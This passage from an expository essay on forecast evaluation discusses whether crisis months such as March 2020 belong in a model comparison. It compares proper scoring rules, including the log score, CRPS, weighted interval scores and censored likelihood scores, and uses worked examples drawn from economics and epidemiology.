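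The direction of the error is predictable, though. In the growth study, the drifting autoregression led the plain one by 0.10 nats a quarter at the four-quarter horizon. The drifting model did worst in the weak quarters, so leaving them out would increase its lead. If those quarters were exactly a tenth of the test, the lead would rise to about 0.26 nats.

Counting every month also guards against undue praise for a forecaster who predicts one rare event. *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, which draws on laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters, finds that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment overall. Warwick Business School's *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few forecasters in the survey who correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus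 was low. Sohn credited the insight to a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. An average over all periods includes those results as well as the success.

### Expected scores and a single sample

The theorem concerns expected scores and a forecaster who knows in advance which outcomes will count. Neither condition quite fits an analyst looking back at March 2020. A modeller who chose normal shocks in 2005 was not exploiting a decision that someone else made fifteen years later. Defenders of full counting can answer that dropping the month favours models with thin tails, whether or not anyone planned it.

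The analyst also has only one realised sample, and it may contain too many crises. If a fall of 17% or more comes only once in 250 years, as model B implies, a five-year test that happens to include one gives such falls 50 times their long-run weight. Using a proper scoring rule doesn't correct for this, because propriety holds only in expectation.

Counting every month gives the right score on average, because over many tests those with too many crises balance those with none. The score in a particular test is still often wrong. Dropping crisis months produces an error in the same direction every time. This is a good reason for a profession that runs hundreds of comparisons to count every month, but it is less helpful to someone who must choose a model from a single test.

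Nor does the theorem forbid every division of the test period. Suppose that the weight depends on something known when the forecaster issued the forecast, such as the previous month's volatility. Call it $x$. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[w(x)\,S(f,Y)\mid x\big]=w(x)\,\mathbb E\big[S(f,Y)\mid x\big].$$

For the forecaster, $w(x)$ is a constant, so an honest report is still the best one. Lerch and colleagues make the same point about grouping cases by the forecast itself. An analyst may therefore compare models over months that began in turbulence, or over months in which a model forecast a wide range of outcomes. March 2020 would probably be in the turbulent group, since the turmoil began in late February. A crash after a calm month would still count in full, in the calm group.

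### Dropping a month discards part of the evidence

The log score has a property that gives full counting extra support. A model's density for a whole series of outcomes is the product of the densities that it gave to each outcome in turn, given the earlier ones:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

In Bayesian statistics, the usual measure of how strongly data support a model is the marginal likelihood, and its logarithm is the sum of the model's log scores. Dropping a month therefore removes that month's contribution to the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods.

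Dropping March 2020 from the dispersion test discards nearly all the evidence for heavier tails. Over all 252 outcomes, the Student-t model leads the normal model by 16.7 nats, which means its joint density is about 18 million times as high. Without March 2020, that ratio is 1.1. The burst model's ratio falls from about 5 billion to 100.

Dropping a month also makes the total hard to interpret if the month stays in the data used to fit later forecasts, as it usually does. The product of the remaining factors is then not the model's density for the remaining months. The later forecasts may be better because they use data from the crisis, while the total leaves out the model's failure to forecast it.

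Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that if the order of the observations carries no information, the log score is the only score, up to a scale factor, whose running total is the same however the data are ordered or divided into batches. They also show that the log marginal likelihood equals a sum of average scores over every way of holding back part of the data for testing. Monthly returns do have an order, so the uniqueness result does not strictly apply to them, but the additivity of log scores does.

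Fong and Holmes, however, suggest starting the scores after a training phase, perhaps a tenth or a half of the data, because a model's first forecasts rest almost entirely on its prior, the assumptions about its parameters that the analyst makes before seeing any data. In one of their examples, the data are 100 points scattered around a sloping line. With a very vague prior, the marginal likelihood favoured a flat line by 2 nats. When 10% of the data were used only to train the models, the sloping line scored better.

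Gustafsson and Villani likewise discard the terms for their first 43 quarters. These choices depend on position in the data, so they don't reward misreporting. But Gustafsson and Villani also end their data in 2019 to avoid the extreme movements of the pandemic, which is a choice based on outcomes. They give a formula for removing chosen periods from the total, and note that researchers quite often exclude the pandemic this way.

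Lerch and colleagues make a related argument from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which concerns a choice between two fully specified distributions, one of which generated the data. Among tests that wrongly reject the first equally often, the one most likely to detect the second uses the ratio of their densities, which is equivalent to using the total difference in log score over all observations. A test that ignores some observations can't do better. In simulations with a normal and a Student-t distribution, a Diebold–Mariano test on the ordinary log score had close to the greatest possible power and clearly outperformed tests that concentrated on the far tail.

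Both arguments are weaker when all the models are wrong, as they always are in economics. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers two models, one giving an event a 20% probability and the other 80%. If the true probability is 50%, the models are equally bad. Yet in 100 trials, chance alone will produce a split of 55 to 45 or wider more than a third of the time, and even a 55–45 split favours one model over the other by about a million to one.

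*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) explains that the variance of the log Bayes factor depends on how much the models differ from each other, not directly on how far they are from the truth. The risk of overconfidence is greater when all the models are badly wrong, because they can then be wrong in very different ways. Normal and Student-t forecasts differ most in the far tail, which is where March 2020 fell. The ratio of 18 million is therefore good evidence that the normal model describes such a month worse than the Student-t model does, but the Student-t model may still describe it poorly.

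The log score can also lose its advantage in power. In another of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, where the data had a heavy upper tail and neither forecast was exactly right, the CRPS identified the better forecast more often than the log score did.

### Information and harm in the extremes

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, go further and argue that for heavy-tailed quantities the ordinary observations are mostly noise. They were writing about COVID-19 forecasts. They define a heavy-tailed quantity as one whose probability of exceeding a large value $x$ falls roughly in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$, where a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite if $\alpha$ is below 2, and the mean is infinite if it is below 1. They cite an estimate of $\alpha$ below 1 for pandemic deaths. On this view, a test that leaves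 out the extremes discards the informative observations.

A milder version of the claim holds even for tails much thinner than those of pandemics. Suppose monthly returns follow the Student-t distribution of the worked example, with 5 degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 4%. A forecast of that distribution leads model A by an average of 0.047 nats a month. About four fifths of this lead comes from the 1.2% of months in which the return is above 12% or below -12%. Building up a lead of 3 nats, or odds of 20 to 1, takes about 64 months on average with the extreme months included and more than 300 without them.

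The harm is concentrated in the same months. Taleb and colleagues point out that the Netherlands designs its dykes for extreme sea levels, including levels higher than any on record, and pays little attention to the average. An investor faces a similar problem in the earlier example, where 2% of months bring a fall of 15% to 35%. Reserves that cover all but the worst 1% of months would need to be 9.3% under model A and 25% under the honest forecast. A test without crises would lead the investor to choose A, and the losses in every crisis would then exceed the reserves.

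But if most of the information arrives in rare months, most short tests contain very little of it. With the Student-t returns above, about half of five-year tests have no month beyond 12%. Taleb and colleagues are themselves sceptical of averages for this reason. They calculate that, for a distribution in which 20% of cases account for 80% of the total, an average would need $10^{14}$ observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 draws from a normal distribution. In practice they would treat any quantity with $\alpha$ of 2.5 or less as impossible to forecast, because its average is too unstable.

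Stock returns have thinner tails than Taleb and colleagues' limit, but score differences may not. If returns follow a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, their tail exponent $\alpha$ is 5. The difference in log score between two normal forecasts depends on the square of the return, which halves the exponent to 2.5. A full count relies on the average of these differences, and their exponent is then at the limit.

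Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules cannot assess the tail properties of distributions, and including every month in the average does not change this. Suppose model A is mixed with a one-in-a-million chance of a draw from a distribution with an infinite mean. The mixture has a very different tail, but its log score is never more than about a millionth of a nat below A's. No realistic test could detect the difference unless one of the rare draws occurred.

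An outlier month can be more useful for rejecting a model than for choosing a replacement. Taleb and colleagues argue that a single tail event can falsify a theory, even though a single successful prediction cannot validate one. In the dispersion test, the normal model gave an outcome as high as that of March 2020 a probability of roughly one in a trillion, which is enough to reject its tail. The burst and Student-t models differed by only 1.3 nats that month, too little to choose between them.

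## The case for leaving the month out

Researchers who leave out a crisis month usually want to know how well a model will forecast under future conditions. They argue that after a lockdown, a market closure or a change in how data are collected, the month's data come from a different process, so the model's scores for that month are poor evidence of how well it forecasts in ordinary times.

The argument is strongest when the forecast is meant to show what would have happened without the crisis. *Modelling and short-term forecasting of seasonal mortality* (2025) compares three models by how well they predicted pre-pandemic death rates. It then uses their forecasts for March 2020 to December 2022 as estimates of mortality without COVID-19. Scoring those forecasts against actual deaths would count deaths caused by the pandemic as forecasting error.

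Most forecasters want to predict what will actually happen, so for them the argument depends on how often such months will occur. Let $\mu_{\text{ord}}$ be the expected score difference between two models in an ordinary month, $\mu_{\text{crisis}}$ the expected difference in a crisis month, and $q$ the share of future months that will be crises. The expected score difference in future is

$$(1-q)\,\mu_{\text{ord}}+q\,\mu_{\text{crisis}}.$$

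Leaving the crisis month out amounts to setting $q$ to zero, while counting it in full sets $q$ to the month's share of the test, or 1/60 in a five-year test. Either value may be badly wrong. In the worked example, model B is better than model A only if crashes occur more often than once in 71 months. If crashes never recur, A is better, and leaving the crash out makes a five-year test far more likely to rank A first.

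Researchers give four main reasons for leaving a month out: the data are wrong, the models could not represent the cause, all the models failed alike, or the event will not recur.

### Wrong data

If the recorded outcome is wrong, the score doesn't measure the quality of the forecast. In *The value of robust statistical forecasts in the COVID-19 pandemic*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry, who forecast cases and deaths in real time from March 2020, attribute the abrupt shifts in these data partly to measurement errors and to changes in definitions and testing. If recorded cases jump only because more people take tests, a model that missed the jump may still have forecast infections well.

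But their list of causes also includes policy interventions and rapidly changing trends, which were real changes. A figure can be discarded because it was measured badly, but not just because it was surprising. The share prices of October 1987 and March 2020 were real, so this argument doesn't justify excluding those months for a model that forecast them badly.

Researchers can often correct the figure instead of dropping the month. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, cite evidence that revisions to first estimates of US GDP growth average more than one percentage point at an annual rate. In their own test of monthly US data, they score forecasts against the figures available about six months after the target month. They also exclude eight series from the whole test because publication had stopped, some months were missing, or the measurements were extremely irregular.

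### Causes outside the models

Shanghai sells licence plates for private cars at a monthly auction. Until the end of 2007, bidders submitted a single sealed bid. From January 2008, the auction was open and they could revise their bids twice. *Analyzing the prices of the most expensive sheet iron* (Song and Zhou, 2010) uses three regression models to forecast the average winning price one month ahead.

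The first model uses only the lowest winning price at the previous auction. The second adds the number of plates on offer in the current and previous months. The third uses that price alone before 2008 and adds the number of plates afterwards. It also includes indicator variables for a legal dispute in 2004 and for the new rules.

All three models failed badly in January and March 2008 (there was no auction in February). The table gives each model's mean absolute error in yuan when Song and Zhou fitted it to the previous 24 months.

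| Model | All 71 months | Without January and March 2008 | Before 2008 | After March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price only | 3,230 | 2,750 | 2,170 | 4,076 |
| Lowest price and number of plates | 3,361 | 2,722 | 2,377 | 3,510 |
| With indicator variables | 3,284 | 2,643 | 2,118 | 3,842 |

The price-only model ranks first with January and March 2008 included and last without them. The averages imply that it missed by about 19,800 yuan a month in those two months, while each of the others missed by about 25,400. With a 36-month fitting window, the three models' errors in those months were much closer together. First place still changed, but the model with the number of plates was only 5 yuan ahead of the price-only model over all months and only 17 yuan behind it without the two.

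There is a good case for exclusion here. No model based on past prices and numbers of plates could have predicted the effect of new auction rules, and a smaller error in January and March is little reason to expect better forecasts later. Selecting months by their outcomes rewards misreporting, but an analyst could have justified dropping January because of the rule change alone, without looking at the price. The case for dropping March is less clear because the rule change affected its forecasts indirectly, through their use of January's lowest winning price, which had plunged.

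But the same reasoning implies that dropping two months isn't enough. The new rules were permanent. Song and Zhou estimate that the rules lowered the average price by about 3,020 yuan, and all three models had larger errors afterwards than before. For someone forecasting prices in 2010, the 48 months before the change also came from a different process. The model that includes the number of plates had the largest error in those months and the smallest in the 21 months after March 2008. Dropping only January and March leaves an average taken mostly over months under the old rules. The 21 later months are the more relevant test, though they are a small sample.

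A cause outside the models doesn't always ruin their forecasts. *Sequential Learning and Economic Benefits from Dynamic Term Structure Models* (Dubiel-Teleszynski, Kalogeropoulos and Karouzakis, 2022) forecasts returns on US government bonds using models with normally distributed shocks and therefore no lower limit on interest rates. Researchers doubted that such models would work once rates were close to zero after the 2008 crisis, and most earlier studies used data that ended in 2007. The paper tests its models separately on 1997–2007 and 2008–2018.

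Contrary to those doubts, most of the models did better in the second test. Here, the benefit to an investor is the certain return that would be worth as much as switching to the model from a benchmark without predictability. For one simple model, with ten-year bonds and a six-month horizon, this benefit rose from 1.73% a year in the first test to 2.44% in the second. Another simple model produced gains in the first test but none in the second, a failure that a test ending in 2007 would not have shown.

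A model can allow for the size of a shock without representing its cause. The Student-t model in the dispersion test contained no information about viruses, yet it gave the outcome of March 2020 a far higher density than the normal model did. The fact that nobody could have foreseen the event is a reasonable excuse for a point forecast, but a weaker one for a predictive density, which should leave room for events that nobody foresees.

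### Comparisons with and without the pandemic

Many macroeconomic comparisons end in 2019 or report results with and without the pandemic. In an appendix, *Coarsened Bayesian VARs* (2023) repeats its point and density comparisons on a sample ending in December 2019. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) uses machine-learning models, including random forests and neural networks, to estimate Singapore's GDP growth in the current quarter. It compares them with three benchmarks over the whole test period, with and without the pandemic, and separately before, during and after the pandemic.

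The effect on the ranking varies. In the dispersion test, leaving out March 2020 changed several positions but not the winner. In *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026), exclusion reverses the main result for one variable but barely affects the others.

The corrected forecast is the average forecast in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters plus half of the previous quarter's error. If the survey was one point too low last quarter, the correction raises the next forecast by half a point. The table shows the corrected forecast's root mean squared error divided by that of the original. A value below 1 means the correction helped. The tests run from 1969 to mid-2025, except for inflation, which starts in 1981.

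| Variable | All quarters | Without 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| GDP | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Industrial production | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.99 | 1.00 |

For unemployment, the correction makes the error 16% larger with the pandemic included and 14% smaller without it. The 12 excluded quarters are about 5% of the test. Excluding them also reverses the result when Liu and Vasnev account for forecasters not yet knowing the previous quarter's error when they answer the survey. If that error is estimated from the survey itself, the correction makes the forecast error 26% larger with the pandemic and 5% smaller without it.

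The pandemic matters so much because the correction assumes that errors persist. Let $e$ be the survey's last error and $e'$ the error it is about to make. The correction changes the next squared error by

$$\Big(e'-\frac e2\Big)^2-e'^2=\frac{e^2}{4}-e\,e'.$$

The correction helps only if the new error has the same sign as the old one and is more than a quarter as large. Unemployment rose sharply in the spring of 2020 and soon began to fall, so the correction carried a huge error into quarters where it no longer applied.

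The financial crisis had the opposite effect. The ratio for unemployment is 0.89 for 2000–2008 and 0.94 for 2010–2019, but 0.83 for 2000–2019, so the correction must have done even better in 2009, presumably because the survey underestimated unemployment for several quarters in a row. Liu and Vasnev's preferred results include the crisis that favoured their method but not the one that hurt it. Their advice to use a correction of about a half is reasonable for someone who expects the next crisis to resemble 2009, but it could be harmful in another sudden jump and rebound.

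Liu and Vasnev compare their exclusion with treating the interrupted period as missing data, an approach described in *Forecasting interrupted time series* (Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar, 2025). That paper also discusses several alternatives, including reducing the period's weight and using models that adapt quickly. Treating a period as missing requires deciding when it ended, and Liu and Vasnev are inconsistent about this. They exclude 2022 as part of the pandemic but include it in a separate test of the period "after COVID", in which the correction reduces the unemployment error by 26%.

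### When all the models fail alike

Pretrained models learn general patterns from large collections of real or artificial series. Carriero and colleagues compare their own pretrained model with two others, Chronos-2 and Moirai2-Small, and with conventional statistical models. Their test runs from August 1999 to December 2024 but leaves out forecasts for January to June 2020. They say the disruption in those months would distort the comparison.

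A month that all the models forecast badly can distort the reported ratios of each model's root mean squared error to that of a simple autoregression. Suppose that over 100 months the autoregression's squared error averages 1 and a rival's averages 0.81, so that the ratio is 0.90. If we add one month in which both have a squared error of 400, the ratio rises to 0.98, and a 10% improvement shrinks to 2%. Leaving that month out makes the usual size of the improvement easier to see, but it isn't needed to rank the models, because the rival's lead in total squared error is 19 either way.

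If leaving the month out changes the ranking, one model did better in the crisis, and the dispute is over whether that should count. The exclusion then cannot be justified by saying that the month affected every model equally.

Plenty of evidence shows that models differ in how well they perform during crises. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) finds that pretrained models remained broadly resilient when COVID-19 disrupted GDP growth, but had small systematic biases afterwards. Carriero and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Guerron-Quintana and others in which Chronos-2 had its largest advantage over a conventional Bayesian model during crises. A test of pretrained models that leaves out 2020 may therefore omit some of their best months.

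Siliverstovs (2017), in *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time*, found a similar pattern in an earlier period. Over 107 quarters from 1985 to 2011, a model with twelve monthly indicators forecast GDP growth better than simple benchmarks did. Most of the evidence for this advantage came from the 14 recession quarters, especially those of 2007–2009. In expansions, the gains were very modest at best. A researcher who dropped the recessions would find little reason to use the larger model, even though it was useful during them.

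### Events that are not expected to recur

A lockdown like that of 2020 may never happen again, but something else could cause a shock of the same size. Forecasters have treated a crisis as exceptional before. Siliverstovs lists studies that reported results both for a full sample and for one that ended before the 2008 crisis, in 2006, 2007 or mid-2008. The usual cut-off has since moved to 2019, and tests that leave out the pandemic now routinely include 2008.

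In Carriero and colleagues' test, the model forecasts the Federal Reserve's policy rate well overall because it did very well during the monetary easing of 2008–2009. Before 2008, a forecaster could have dismissed a collapse of the banking system as just as unlikely as governments closing much of the economy, as they did in 2020, even though 2008 was arguably a severe recession of a familiar kind.

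Extreme observations also occurred before the pandemic. *Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs* (2022) compares models of 7, 15 and 30 economic variables. At each size, the data favoured a version that allows occasional outliers, which the paper interprets as evidence of infrequent extremes even before COVID-19. *Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks* (2023) tests models with a flexible distribution of shocks on data from 1977 to early 2022. These models forecast inflation, growth and unemployment better than a standard model, and the improvement came largely from the financial crisis and the pandemic. The flexible distribution helped in both crises, although their causes were very different.

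An unusual period can also provide information about a relationship that continues afterwards. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) scores language models' estimates of economic indicators, using weights based on how surprises in past releases moved share prices. As a check, the study re-estimates the weights without March to December 2020, which removes 120 of 2,163 observations. It keeps the full-sample weights for its main results because the pandemic releases moved markets and contained information about how investors react to surprises.

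Anyone who expects a crisis not to recur can calculate how rare such months must be for the ranking without them to be right. In the dispersion test, plain HAR beats the three-regime model by 0.019 nats a month when March 2020 is left out, but it trailed that model by 21.1 nats in that month. If those differences are typical, plain HAR is the better choice only if such months come less than about once in 1,100 months, or 93 years. To justify choosing it, one would have to believe that comparable shocks from any cause, not just lockdowns, will be that rare.

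## The case for keeping the month but limiting its weight

Some researchers keep months such as March 2020 in the average because a model that forecast them badly made a real error. But they doubt that one error should count as much as years of ordinary forecasts. They blame the score, whose penalty can grow much faster than the error itself, and propose scores whose penalty grows more slowly or stops growing beyond some point.

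### How fast the penalty grows

Suppose the outcome is a distance $m$ from the centre of a forecast with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a normal forecast, the part of the log score that depends on $m$ is

$$-\frac{m^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For a Student-t forecast with $\nu$ degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, it is

$$-\frac{\nu+1}{2}\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{m^2}{(\nu-2)\sigma^2}\Big).$$

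The first penalty grows with the square of the miss and the second with its logarithm. Once the miss is large, the CRPS of either forecast grows linearly, so increasing the miss by one point raises the CRPS by one point.

If the fall in the worked example had been 34% instead of 17%, model A's log score would have dropped by another 27 nats, from −11.3 to −38.4. The Student-t forecast's log score would have dropped by only another 3.8 nats, and doubling a miss never lowers that score by more than 4.2. Model A's CRPS would have risen by 17 points.

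The quadratic penalty comes from the normal density, not from the log score itself. A modeller who considers it too harsh can issue a forecast with heavier tails, as defenders of full counting would recommend.

In *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, Bolin and Wallin (2019) call a score robust if it stays bounded however far the outcome moves from the forecast. Neither the log score nor the CRPS is robust in this sense. The CRPS is less sensitive to outliers than the log score for normal forecasts, but for Laplace forecasts, whose density falls exponentially on both sides, both penalties grow linearly.

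Their definition concerns the level of a score, whereas a ranking depends on the difference between scores. In the worked example, that difference was bounded under the CRPS but not under the log score. The CRPS therefore limits one month's effect on a ranking, though not how much that month can worsen the average score.

A bounded difference in scores can still be large enough to decide a comparison. In an example from Bolin and Wallin, two models each forecast two quantities. Both models predict the first quantity exactly, but the first model's forecast has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the second's has 0.1. Both expect the other quantity to be about 5, but it is 0.5, more than five standard deviations away. The second model's forecast of that quantity is slightly lower and slightly wider, which gives it the better average on both the log score (−6.38 against −6.42) and the CRPS (1.97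 against 2.02), even though its forecast of the first quantity was ten times less precise.

### Interval scores for COVID-19 forecasts

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of US deaths and hospital admissions from many research teams. Earlier influenza and dengue forecasting challenges had used the log score. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* why the hub used a different score.

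One practical reason not to use the log score was that it needs a density, and the teams submitted only a median and 11 prediction intervals. The widest interval should contain the outcome 98% of the time, but nothing in the submission determines the density outside it. With more than 50 states and territories, even a perfectly calibrated model would have about one outcome a week outside that interval. The analyst would have to make up the density there, and the made-up values would strongly affect the average score.

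The hub's score builds on the interval score. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$, this is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac2\alpha\,(l-y)^+ +\frac2\alpha\,(y-u)^+,$$

where $(x)^+$ equals $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. A forecaster pays for the width of the interval and, if the outcome falls outside, for the distance to the nearer end. The weighted interval score combines the absolute error of the median with the scores of all $K$ intervals:

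$$\text{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\Big(\tfrac12|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\Big),$$

where $m$ is now the forecast median. With many evenly spaced intervals, it approximates the CRPS.

Bracher and colleagues also prefer scores that give credit to forecasts for being close to the outcome. In their example, one forecast of hospital beds needed has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and another has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. If 190 beds are needed, the log score slightly favours the first forecast (−9.37 against −9.69) because it is more spread out. The weighted interval score clearly favours the second (87.8 against 103.9). A hospital that prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second, so the second was more useful, though both were far too low.

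They expected large misses to be more common for COVID-19 deaths than for seasonal influenza, which has a longer record. But they accept that a conservative evaluation with the log score may be better where a single badly wrong forecast would have very serious consequences.

To see how much the choice of score mattered, they compared 26 models from a US influenza forecasting challenge in 2016–17. Two of the models did fairly well on the interval scores but exceptionally badly on the log score, because their central forecasts were accurate but their tails were too light. The same three models ranked best on every score. The choice mattered most for models like model A or the normal model in the dispersion test, which forecast ordinary outcomes well but give extreme ones almost no probability.

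### Weighting a region of outcomes

Another approach keeps the log score but uses it in full only for outcomes in a chosen region. Simply multiplying each log score by a weight would reward misreporting. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008), in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails*, propose a censored likelihood score that avoids this. With a weight $w(y)$ between 0 and 1, it is

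$$w(y)\ln f(y)+\big(1-w(y)\big)\ln\!\Big(1-\int w(z)f(z)\,dz\Big),$$

and higher is better. If $w$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, an outcome inside receives the ordinary log score. An outcome outside receives the logarithm of the total probability that the forecast gave to landing outside.

Researchers mostly use the score to focus on a tail, such as large losses. Diks and colleagues note that the region can also be the centre, which may matter most to a central bank trying to keep inflation within a range. A central region limits the weight of a crisis month. Suppose the region covers returns between −12% and 12%. A gave returns outside it a probability of 0.27%, so it scores −5.9 in the month of −17%. B gave them 1.6% and scores −4.1. The difference of 1.8 nats would be the same for a fall of 13% or 50%. Under the ordinary log score, the difference was 3.0 nats and would be larger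 for a deeper fall.

The censored score also rewards heavy tails less. The Student-t forecast had the best log score of the three in the crash, but B has a better censored score because the Student-t forecast gave returns beyond 12% in either direction a probability of only 1.2%. The Student-t forecast had a better log score than B at −17% because of how it distributed probability within the tail, which the censored score ignores.

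Diks and colleagues explain the formula as an experiment in two stages. The first reveals only whether the outcome lies in the region, and the second reveals its exact value if it does. The censored score is the log probability (or density) of everything revealed, so it is a genuine likelihood for a coarser observation. The proof that it is proper uses the inequality $\ln x\le x-1$. Let $p$ be the true density, let $P$ be the true probability of the region, and let $F$ be the probability that forecast $f$ gives it. Then

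$$\int_{\text{region}}p\,\ln\frac fp\;\le\;F-P,\qquad (1-P)\ln\frac{1-F}{1-P}\;\le\;P-F .$$

The left-hand sides add up to the expected advantage of reporting $f$ instead of $p$, and the right-hand sides add up to zero, so misreporting gives no expected advantage. Simple weighting keeps only the first inequality, so a forecaster can gain by overstating the probability of the region.

In the earlier example in which 2% of months were crises, excluding the crises favoured A over the honest forecaster. Under the censored score, A gains at most about one nat on the honest forecaster between one crisis and the next, then loses 2.1 nats when the crisis comes. The honest forecaster therefore wins in the long run, even though the score doesn't depend on the size of the fall.

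Diks and colleagues simulated 10,000 series of 2,000 observations from a standard normal distribution and compared the true density with a Student-t density in the region below −2.5. Simple weighting almost always favoured the heavy-tailed Student-t density, whereas the censored score favoured the true one.

The threshold-weighted CRPS of Gneiting and Ranjan applies a similar idea to distances:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w(z)\,\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz .$$

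$F$ is again the forecast's cumulative distribution function. For each threshold $z$, the squared term is a proper score for the probability that the outcome will be at or below $z$. The weights on the thresholds don't depend on the outcome, so the total remains proper. With weight only on thresholds between −12% and 12%, A's score in the crash falls from 14.7 to about 9.7, but the gap between A and B barely changes, from 0.56 to 0.54, because the ordinary CRPS had already limited it.

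Lerch and colleagues applied both weighted scores to their perfect, unconditional and extremist forecasts, with weight only on the highest 5% of outcomes. The extremist forecast had ranked first when they evaluated the forecasts on only those outcomes. Under both weighted scores, the perfect forecast ranked first and the extremist ranked last.

de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, generalise the censored likelihood score. They first replace every outcome outside the region with a single label, do the same to the forecasts, and then apply any strictly proper score. They also extend the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which supported full counting, and show that a likelihood-ratio test on the censored data is the most powerful test focused on the region. Censoring therefore makes the best use of the evidence that the analyst has decided to keep, though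 it cannot recover what the analyst has discarded.

De Punder and colleagues criticise the threshold-weighted CRPS because, for many regions, its value also depends on details of the forecast outside the region. With a central region, two forecasts that are identical inside it can score differently because one puts more probability in the left tail and the other in the right. An investor might welcome that, and they accept that such scores can have their own merits.

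The same idea can apply to the forecasts themselves. In *Censored Density Forecasts*, Mitchell and Weale (2022) fit a density to the middle of the data and count outliers without using their size. An earlier version (Mitchell and Weale, 2021) applies this method to past forecast errors of the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England to measure risk after shocks such as the financial crisis and COVID-19. The method suits someone who believes outliers come from a different, unknown distribution but still wants to know how often they occur.

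### Adjusting for scale

Even without outliers, the CRPS has the weakness of giving more weight to volatile months. Bolin and Wallin show that when a forecaster misjudges the centre or spread of a distribution by a small fraction of its true standard deviation, the expected loss in CRPS is proportional to that standard deviation. Under squared error, the loss from a misplaced centre is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. For the same relative mistake, a month with a true standard deviation of 12% therefore counts three times as much as a month with 4% under the CRPS, and nine times as much under squared error. The two months count equally under the log score.

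They propose a scaled CRPS,

$$-\frac{\mathbb E|X-y|}{\mathbb E|X-X'|}-\frac12\ln \mathbb E|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast and higher is better. The first term divides the average distance to the outcome by the forecast's own spread, and the second stops forecasters from gaining by inflating that spread. The score is proper.

Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 series of 600 observations in which volatility rose and fell. They counted how often each score ranked the true model above versions that slightly overstated or understated its scale. The scaled CRPS and the log score did almost equally well, and the ordinary CRPS did considerably worse. In a study of pedestrian counts on 227 streets in Stockholm, removing about 20 of the busiest streets halved the average CRPS but changed the average scaled CRPS much less. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules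 for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) raises the same problem for extreme rainfall at different places.

Scaling the CRPS corrects for turbulence that the forecasts anticipated, but it is worse than leaving the CRPS unscaled for limiting the effect of an unexpected crash. A and B had their usual narrow distributions in the month of −17%, so dividing by the spread makes the miss look larger for A than for B. The gap between them is 0.64, compared with an average gap of 0.017 the other way in an ordinary month, so the crash cancels 37 ordinary months, up from 18 under the unscaled CRPS. The gap also keeps growing with the size of the fall.

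Dependence on scale is not always a defect, either. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts in counties of different sizes, where weighting each county equally would give more weight to each resident of a small county.

### Scoring on a log scale

Epidemic counts can rise a hundredfold within weeks, so a few peaks dominate an average of absolute errors. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, propose taking the logarithm of both the forecast and the outcome before computing the CRPS:

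$$\text{CRPS}(F_{\log},\ln y),\qquad F_{\log}(x)=F(e^x).$$

Scoring forecasts on a log scale measures relative error, so forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur gets the same penalty as forecasting 2 when 4 occur. It also measures how well a model forecast the growth rate, since an epidemic that grows at a steady rate follows a straight line on a log scale.

Bosse and colleagues compared scores on the original and log scales for seven models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, using forecasts for 32 countries from March 2021 to December 2022. On the original scale, the largest penalties tended to come at peaks, when models predicted further growth but cases were already falling. On the log scale, failures to predict a rise from a low level mattered more. Rankings for individual forecasts mostly stayed the same, but rankings by average score changed noticeably because different weeks and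 countries now had the most influence on the average.

For forecasts of cases two weeks ahead, one model ranked higher on the log scale because it had often overshot, which that scale penalises less. The hub's simple baseline model ranked lower because its forecasts often included zero, which makes them extremely wide in relative terms. The hub's ensemble, a combination of the submitted forecasts, ranked first on both scales.

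Transforming the data before scoring changes what the models are forecasting but keeps the score proper. Taking logarithms of the CRPS values afterwards makes it improper. In a simulation where the true standard deviation was 1 on the log scale, a reported standard deviation of 0.9 scored best under that procedure, so it rewarded overconfidence.

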